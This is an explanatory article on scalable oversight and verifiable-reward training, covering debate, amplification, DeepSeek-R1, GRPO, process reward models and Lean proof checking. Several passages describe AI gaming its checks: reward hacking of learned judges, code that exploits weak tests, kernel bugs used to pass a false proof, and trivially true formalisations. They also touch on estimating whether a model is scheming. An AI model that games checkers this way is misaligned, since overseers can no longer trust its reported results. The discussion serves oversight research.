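# Are Decomposed Overseers Still Needed When Models Are Trained on Verifiable Rewards?

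## What are decomposed oversight and verifiable-reward training?

Decomposed oversight evaluates an AI model's work by splitting the judgement into smaller questions that a person or a weaker model can answer, then combining the answers. Verifiable-reward training improves a model by using a computer program to mark its outputs and reinforcing the ones that pass. Decomposed oversight comes from AI safety research of around 2018, and verifiable-reward training took its present name in late 2024. Both are meant to give developers a way to tell good work from bad, which they need to train a model to do a task well.

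Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the training signal comes from. In Go, the rules determine who won, so the signal is "algorithmic". For tasks such as labelling images or driving, a person can show the model what to do or rate what it did. Other tasks are "beyond human scale". For example, nobody understands enough of a city's transit system to judge a new design at a glance, and the results of building it arrive years too late to learn from. Decomposed oversight began as an attempt to handle tasks beyond human scale. Verifiable-reward training works on algorithmic tasks, and its success there has raised the question of how much decomposed overseers are still needed.

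### Four proposals from 2018

Factored cognition is the simplest version of the idea. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, opens with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and 100 assistants in turn. The question is how much the whole tree could work out. In a May 2018 talk, Ought described a practical form in which each person works on one question in an isolated workspace and sees only as much of the larger problem as the question and the answers to its sub-questions contain.

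Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns such a tree into training data. A person H receives a question, breaks it into useful sub-questions, puts each to a copy of the current model X, and composes an answer from the replies. X then learns to predict that composed answer directly. This makes X a slightly better assistant, so the next round of composed answers improves too, and the person with several copies continues to outperform the model alone. The teamwork can be inefficient, because X still has something to learn if ten copies together do ten per cent better than one.

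Recursive reward modelling keeps a person as the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose, and the user rates the novel with their help. Users train the assistants the same way, on narrower tasks. According to the paper, the split must cover every aspect of the work, because the new model may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction.

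Debate sets two models against each other in front of a human judge. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and that neither side can usefully answer. The full case for Bali is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. treat as a question for experiments.

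Debate also splits a question into parts, although nobody draws up a list of sub-questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a million. Irving and colleagues have her also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In amplification, a person has to think of the revealing sub-question, whereas in debate the opponent finds it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a 2019 analysis of the debate game, also compares debate to factored cognition, since both end in pieces small enough for a person to settle.

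All four proposals assume that a judgement too big for one person can be broken into smaller judgements that a person can make. The early evidence for this was slight. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The program needed to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, while ordinary training on correct answers used tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues said clearly that this did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels of an image identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

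Researchers now group these methods under scalable oversight, the search for ways to let weaker evaluators reliably judge stronger systems. The LessWrong forum's entry *Scalable Oversight* lists debate and amplification among its variants.

### Splitting the work and splitting the judgement

People can split a task into parts to complete it, or split a judgement into parts to check work that someone else did as a whole. Ought tried both. In its relay programming experiment, participants solved programming puzzles by combining small contributions. In its factored evaluation experiments, participants judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

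Christiano and colleagues conceded from the start that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their method therefore discards the decomposition after training, and the finished model may solve the task in a completely different way. Irving and colleagues likewise stressed that debate doesn't restrict how the debaters work internally, because they wanted safe methods to compete with unsafe ones. The model being judged can thus be end-to-end, meaning that developers train it to produce the whole answer without requiring it to divide the task into subtasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer places such systems at the "outcome-based" end of a spectrum and systems built from human-understandable steps at the other.

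A decomposed overseer is an evaluator that splits a judgement into sub-questions, answers each of them and combines the answers into one verdict. The last step is called aggregation. The alternative is a holistic judge, a person or model that looks at the whole output and gives a single verdict. Recursive reward modelling is the clearest case of a decomposed overseer in the 2018 papers. Iterated amplification is a borderline case because the model in the experiments learned to copy the decomposed system's answers, but the authors expected to derive a reward from that system instead in many important applications.

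Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) sets out the consequences of choosing between copying and rewarding. A model trained to copy a tree of human reasoners can at best match the tree, whereas one trained to win the tree's approval may produce ideas that none of the humans would have had, provided they can recognize a good idea. It may also learn to produce ideas that merely sound good, since training rewards only approval. A decomposed overseer therefore has to judge ideas accurately even when training pushes the model to please it.

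### Rewards from a program

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In verifiable-reward training, often abbreviated RLVR, the reward comes from a checker, which is a program that decides whether an output is correct, for example by comparing it with an answer key, running a test suite or checking a proof. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models.

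The procedure is short. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer. A checker compares the answer with the known solution, or tests it against the stated constraints. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and an incorrect one earns nothing, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that rewarded answers become more likely. Lambert and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]\big]$$

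Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and π_θ the model under training. The checker set *v* to 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The team used roughly 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were modest, with the smaller model going from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school word problems and the larger one staying at 93.5%. Still, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this training stage as a precursor of modern reasoning models.

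One of those models was DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had an early version of the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set place, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the correct answer. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the result. The rival approach, process supervision, gives feedback on the individual steps of a solution. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use learned reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

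*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the rewards from checkers as reliable and beyond the model's direct manipulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) allows one failure mode, in which an output passes the check without being correct, as when code exploits weak test cases. This exception is broad because it applies to every partial checker, meaning one that tests only some of what matters about an output, and test suites are nearly always partial.

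When no checker exists, developers often score outputs with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model judges each criterion and the scores are combined into one reward. A rubric is already a small decomposed overseer, since it splits the evaluation into criteria, though it doesn't split those criteria further.

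### Three tasks

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove a lemma in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The program accepts or rejects the proof, and nobody has to follow the argument.

Now suppose a software company asks a model to fix a bug in a code repository that comes with tests. The tests are a partial checker, because they show whether the program behaves correctly only in the cases somebody thought to write down. An engineer could probably understand any one fix in an afternoon, but not several hundred fixes a day, so the time human review takes matters here as much as the limits of human understanding.

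Finally, suppose an AI developer asks a model whether a new AI model is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) studies a central part of this task: estimating the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. No checker exists for this estimate, because the developer cannot put the model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so the evidence has to be indirect.

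Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people struggle to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one immediately. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not just varied. Bowkis and colleagues put safety assessments in this group, and their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence.

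What would a decomposed overseer do with the model's advice? Christiano and colleagues sketched a question tree for comparing two transit designs, which starts from usefulness, cost and risk and works down to matters such as waiting times and maintenance. A tree for the release decision, using the kinds of evidence that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, might begin like this:

- How likely is it that the new model is scheming?
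  - Does it answer honestly?
    - How did it score on the honesty tests, and does a rerun give the same score?
    - Did anything in the test setting reveal that it was a test?
    - Do the test questions resemble what users will ask?
  - Do experiments on other models bear on this one?
    - Did the detection method catch a small model that researchers had trained to deceive?
    - How relevant is that small model to the new one?
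  - Do measurements of the model's internal activity show signs of deception?
    - Has the method behind them worked on models whose aims researchers already knew?
  - How much do these answers show in combination?
    - Which of them rest on the same assumption, and would fail together if it were false?

The questions at the tips of the tree differ in kind. A program can do the rerun. Anyone can open the folder and look for a file called scheming_test.py, a slip that Bowkis and colleagues imagine an automated researcher making. But how relevant a small, deliberately deceptive model is to a large new one is a matter of judgement, and experts may disagree. The question about shared assumptions belongs to aggregation and can't be answered by inspecting a single experiment.

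### Two claims

The redundancy claim is that checkers have made decomposed oversight unnecessary in mathematics and code. Christiano and colleagues anticipated it in an appendix to their 2018 paper, where they wrote that with an external measure of quality, no human would need to propose a decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei's conditions for easy verification include low noise, meaning that the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible. The redundancy claim depends on that condition. A proof checker comes close to meeting it for the Lean lemma, at least if the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. For the bug fix, how closely the tests meet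 it depends on what they leave out.

The mismatch claim is that models' abilities have moved furthest beyond what decomposition can check on the tasks that lack a checker. This claim concerns the gap between what a model can do and what an overseer can check, so it can hold even if models are weakest on those tasks. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, suggests they are when he observes that models improve rapidly on verifiable tasks while many other tasks, including creative and strategic work, lag. For example, a model might be excellent at writing proofs that divide neatly into checkable steps, but only fair at judging safety, with assessments that no tree of questions can sort into sound and unsound. The gap is hard to measure because scoring a model's safety advice already requires someone who can tell good advice from bad.

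Tasks without a checker also come in different kinds. Cleo Nardo's *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* (2026) compares splitting tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Bowkis and colleagues say people can supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as writing, but not others, such as a release decision. The mismatch claim could therefore hold for a release decision but not for a short story.

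## Why did rewards for correct results displace step-by-step supervision?

In 2023 the strongest published evidence favoured grading a model's reasoning step by step. By January 2025 DeepSeek had trained a leading reasoning model without grading the steps. This reversal is the best support for the redundancy claim in mathematics, because a step-by-step grader is a simple decomposed overseer in which each sub-question is about a single step.

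### Grading steps and grading answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the process-based version, a language model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained on the ones that reached the right number. It repeated this over several rounds.

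The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often, 22.3% of the time with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision. Outcome supervision needed far less human labelling, one to four tokens (word fragments) per question instead of hundreds. But among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of those from the process-trained model and 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model. One solution from the outcome-trained model correctly concluded that a character uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The annotators disagreed often enough to leave the size of the gap uncertain, though a gap remained when a reward model picked the best solution from each set.

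Uesato and colleagues advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They added that process feedback requires people who understand the task, and suggested using amplification or debate to extend that understanding.

About six months later, step-level grading showed a clearer advantage in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which moved to MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, and to models built from GPT-4. Human labellers marked the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake, to produce PRM800K, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team used these labels to train a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied those probabilities to score the whole solution.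 They compared it with an outcome reward model, which learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right.

Each reward model then selected one of many candidate solutions to each problem. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, and its lead over the outcome model widened as the number of candidates grew. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

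The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on identical data with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step-level grading did better again, which they credited to its more precise feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning where an attempt failed is much more informative than learning only that it failed. They also thought the DeepMind result was consistent with theirs, because in their data a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and did better only when they scaled it up.

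This was good news for safety researchers. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but the method that rewarded human-endorsed reasoning also performed better. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax and thought it could lead more developers to adopt process supervision. However, they did not train the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model, leaving reinforcement learning as a next step. Picking from a fixed pool of solutions is a less demanding test of a reward model than training, in which the model keeps changing what it writes to get higher scores.

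Results with reinforcement learning were less clear. Uesato and colleagues had trained models against both kinds of reward model and got almost the same final-answer error, 12.7% with the outcome version and 12.9% with the process version. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) later compared the two on a small model, using a learned reward model in both cases, and step-level rewards did better. But a reward model may stop being good enough as the model under training improves, so the team retrained it on fresh outputs. *DeepSeekMath* also reported that about 20% of the PRM800K labels were wrong, even though they had been carefully made.

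### What DeepSeek-R1 did without

DeepSeek's next major reasoning project dropped the learned judge for reasoning tasks. The simpler of the two models described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, and it did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. In competition programming, a program ran the code against test cases. The team left out written proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

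During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. Its solutions also grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, though nobody rewarded these behaviours directly. DeepSeek's researchers had suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model explores. If so, a step grader has another drawback, because it rewards only the steps it classifies as good.

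DeepSeek's researchers tried process rewards early in the project, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, they wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the rest of training. They also tried tree search, a method used in DeepMind's Go programs, which breaks an answer into parts and explores alternatives for each. There are vastly more ways to continue a piece of text than a game of Go, and they couldn't train a good enough model to judge the partial answers.

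The researchers reported these failures without measurements and warned against concluding that the approaches can't work. They also found process reward models good at guiding a search and at ranking finished solutions, and ranking is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. The two results are compatible because a process reward model can be good at selecting solutions and still be a poor target for training.

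The clearest example of reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* involves a different judge, a reward model that scored whole answers for helpfulness. As training continued, the helpfulness score rose while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The team responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage. This shows that a learned judge can fail when a model is trained against it. But because this judge scored whole answers, the example doesn't show that splitting the judgement into steps makes the problem worse.

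Rewarding only the answer also had drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and adding a reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that outcome-only rewards can raise accuracy while leaving the reasoning brittle or logically inconsistent. These flaws matter to a student who wants to learn from the solution, though not to someone who needs only the final answer.

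### From right and wrong to a training signal

The algorithm behind both DeepSeek models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It needs nothing except a score for each finished answer, and works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, *G* was 16.
2. The checker gives each answer *i* a reward *rᵢ*.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage, *Aᵢ*.
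4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more. If all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that leaves out such groups.

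In the fourth step, training maximises the average over many questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The KL term, as in the Tulu 3 objective, penalises drift from a reference model.

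With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a silly remark in a successful solution becomes more likely along with everything else. But steps that tend to lead to failure appear more often in failed answers, so training discourages them on average over many groups.

GRPO also removes a second model that evaluates partial work. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm it adapts, trains a value model, often about as large as the main one, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. DeepSeek's researchers argued that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids this prediction by using the group's average reward as its baseline.

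### The verifier's law

Jason Wei turned this experience into a general rule, the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
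- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

The law rests on the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. For some of its programming data, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases, then kept the cases that agreed with known correct solutions and exposed flaws in known incorrect ones. Someone still has to decide what counts as correct, but only once per problem, and the checker then applies that decision to every attempt.

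DeepSeek's experience also illustrates why evaluation speed matters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and that it improved little on its predecessor in that area.

As evidence for the law, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to check. This supports the law less than it seems to because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to check struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. Nor has anyone measured the relationship precisely enough to call it "proportional". Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible: fast and accurate checks allow many training updates that each carry a lot of information.

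### Stronger models and fixed checkers

The best argument for the redundancy claim is that the same checking rule can supervise both a weak model and a superhuman one. A rule that compares an answer with 14 gives the same result no matter who wrote the answer or how persuasive the reasoning was.

A learned judge doesn't have this property. It estimates correctness from examples, and training favours whatever scores highest, including outputs the judge overrates. As the model changes, its outputs look less like the examples the judge learned from. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

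Human judges are limited by what they understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A program can score a layout on power consumption and area, but feedback on each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge. If a model designs chips in ways no expert has considered, the program can still measure their power consumption, but the expert may no longer know which decisions to approve.

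This argument applies only to what the checker tests. An answer key doesn't test the reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues noted that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route. A stronger model may also be better at finding the gaps in a partial checker, such as weaknesses in a test suite, so the checker can become less reliable as the model improves, even though the checker's code never changes.

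Progress has been fast where results are easy to check. In an early essay on reasoning models for the research organisation Epoch AI, the writer guessed there was about a 60% chance that an AI would be better than top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027, with 30 days allowed for each. By late 2026, models had proved several famous conjectures, some with proofs checked by a program, and were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rewards from checkers don't explain all of this progress. DeepSeek's early runs on smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, so the starting model matters a great deal, and the latest results also rely on large teams of agents. But models did not need people to approve each step of their reasoning during training to get this far.

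### Step-level rewards return for agents

Process rewards did come back. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a shift of attention from outcome-only supervision towards evaluating steps. In 2026, the main reason for the return was agents, models that take many actions, such as searches or edits, before they finish. If the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which actions helped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, says the signal per step grows sparser and noisier as tasks get longer. It identifies the field's central technical problem as process-level supervision and credit assignment (working out which actions deserve the reward).

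Most of the new methods get their step-level signal from a checker instead of a judge who approves each step. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks during the attempt as well as at the end. For example, if an agent's seventh action raised the number of passed checks from four to six, that action would get the credit. The timing mattered, because adding the same progress information to the score for the whole attempt brought no improvement.

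Other methods use the final result to assign credit to individual steps. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the actions it considers critical. The algorithm compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then strengthens the reward for those that seem to have mattered. This beat the strongest comparable methods on difficult search and research tasks. *TRACE* (2026) also relies on the final checker, and assigns credit to individual tool calls without step labels, a strong judge or a trained process reward model. However, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step-level estimates are noisier than scores for whole attempts, and gets its best results by mixing the two.

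A checker for final answers can also help train a step grader. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model label every step of a solution and then predict whether the whole solution is correct. Only that prediction earns a reward, but careful step labels should make it more accurate. Uesato and colleagues found something similar in 2022. Their reward model, trained only on final answers, matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

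*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatically generated step labels can still be worse than labels from people or from language models acting as judges. *VeriGate* (2026) and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) both point out that learned step graders also bring back the risk of reward hacking. The first tries to add step-level feedback without losing the reliability of the final check, and the second replaces the learned grader with small programs that test each step.

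These methods weaken the idea that outcome rewards alone are enough, but they do little to support a return to the human-labelled step grader of 2023. They mostly make better use of an existing checker. Methods that work backwards from success are less effective when an agent almost never succeeds, because they have few good attempts to learn from. *TRCA* (2026) addresses this case by using a rubric to score how each action changes the agent's situation, and adding those scores to the final reward. Here a small decomposed overseer can distinguish better failures from worse ones, which the checker can't.

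## What is left to oversee in mathematics once proofs can be checked by machine?

DeepSeek left written proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A proof checker can do this for any proof in a formal language such as Lean, so nobody needs to check the reasoning by hand. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, judge the many proofs that exist only in ordinary language, correct faulty answer keys, and find out whether anyone understands the result.

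### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and checking it means checking that its parts fit together. Here is a very short one:

```
theorem apply_rule (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

The theorem says that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. The proof is the `h p` at the end, which applies the implication *h* to the fact *p*. To check it, Lean confirms that *h* needs a proof of P, that *p* is one, and that the result is therefore a proof of Q, as required. A long proof contains many such steps, and Lean accepts it only if every step passes.

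In Lean, a small component called the kernel checks proofs. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that every proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. The rest of the software helps people and models write proofs, and users don't have to trust it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes it as a design principle that the kernel must reject a bad proof on its own, no matter how the proof reached it.

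### Decomposition by machine

The kernel has all the parts of a decomposed overseer. It splits the question of whether a proof is correct into questions about single steps, checks each step, and accepts the proof only if every step passes. It also does what the 2018 proposals were meant to achieve, since a simple program with no mathematical insight can reliably check the work of a far more capable prover. Unlike a human judge in a debate, a machine can also check every branch of the argument. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's kernels checks all of Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

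For formal proofs, there is a convincing case that machine checking automated decomposition rather than refuting it. That case doesn't cover everything models learned from checkers. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics with answer keys, which bypassed decomposition. Training with Lean doesn't necessarily restore process supervision either. If a model is rewarded only when Lean accepts the whole proof, that is still an outcome reward, even though Lean checked every step.

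We can also infer little about other subjects from Lean's success. Logicians had reduced mathematical reasoning to a short list of rules long before anyone trained a language model, and Lean's kernel only has to apply them. No such rules exist for judging a transit design, the kind of task that Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

The kernel is a program, so it can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, that exploited a bug in the kernel. An older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted the value of such second checkers because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura gave some examples. An OpenAI cybersecurity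 model had helped to find more bugs in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

In October 2026, Lean's developers released con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and de Moura warns that bugs could remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. The team therefore also made a version in another programming language, as the same bug is unlikely to affect both. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

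### Does the statement say what its author meant?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Small details of Lean can change what a formal statement means.

Subtraction is a good example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number. When the result would be negative, Lean returns 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose someone forgets this and tries to prove that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3, not 2. The statement is false, so no proof of it will pass, and the author soon finds out that something is wrong.

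The same detail is more dangerous when it makes a statement too easy. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Someone might write the condition *p* + *q* = *n* as a difference:

$$\text{for every even } n \ge 6 \text{ there are primes } p \text{ and } q \text{ with } (p+q)-n=0$$

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number *n* greater than 2 is the sum of two primes *p* and *q*, which in ordinary arithmetic can also be written as *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 6 − 20 as 0, and *p* = *q* = 3 satisfies the equation for every even *n* from 6 up. This version of one of the hardest problems in number theory can therefore be proved in a line or two. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a misleading Goldbach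 statement this way, and all six kernels that checked the proof accepted it. Out of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to the target only for 6. The kernels made no mistake, because the proof does establish the statement they were given.

A failed proof can therefore reveal an error that makes the statement false, but not one that makes it trivial, since the proof then succeeds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret claims of machine checking, gives the harmless example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and a mathematician who knows Lean would spot the problem immediately.

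Other statements take much longer to read. Xena reports that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and this is true of around 38 of the 290 results that have Lean code. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

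Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, confirms that a finished proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file and uses only permitted axioms. A person can then skip the proof, but someone still has to read the short file and any new definitions it depends on. Decomposed overseers are well suited to this job because each definition is a separate question. One person can check the definition of a prime number without knowing anything about the rest.

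### How often do models get the statement wrong?

Models now do much of the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean, which researchers call autoformalisation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean could process it and two language models from different families agreed that it meant the same as the original. The best-equipped system, an agent with several tools, produced valid Lean code for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that counted as faithful. The test was stricter than human reviewers, so some of the rejected translations were fine. But for six of the seven simpler systems, a closer review found real errors in at least 78% of the rejected translations.

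Most of the agent's improvement at writing valid code came from seeing Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional valid statements failed the test of whether they kept the intended meaning. The agent got feedback on validity but not on faithfulness, so it improved more at validity, much as a model does when trained against a partial checker.

Newer models do much better. In the same study, when each model had a single attempt, a judge accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found some change of meaning in 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis. Its main example is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. Replacing "there is a point at least as high as every other" with "for every point there is one at least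 as high" gives a statement that is valid Lean but trivially true, because each point is as high as itself.

Automatic filters catch only the errors their designers expect. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a project that added one filter after another, and each time a new kind of empty formalisation got through. One file defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "true". After the team blocked this, the next attempt had a correct definition but left out the theorem.

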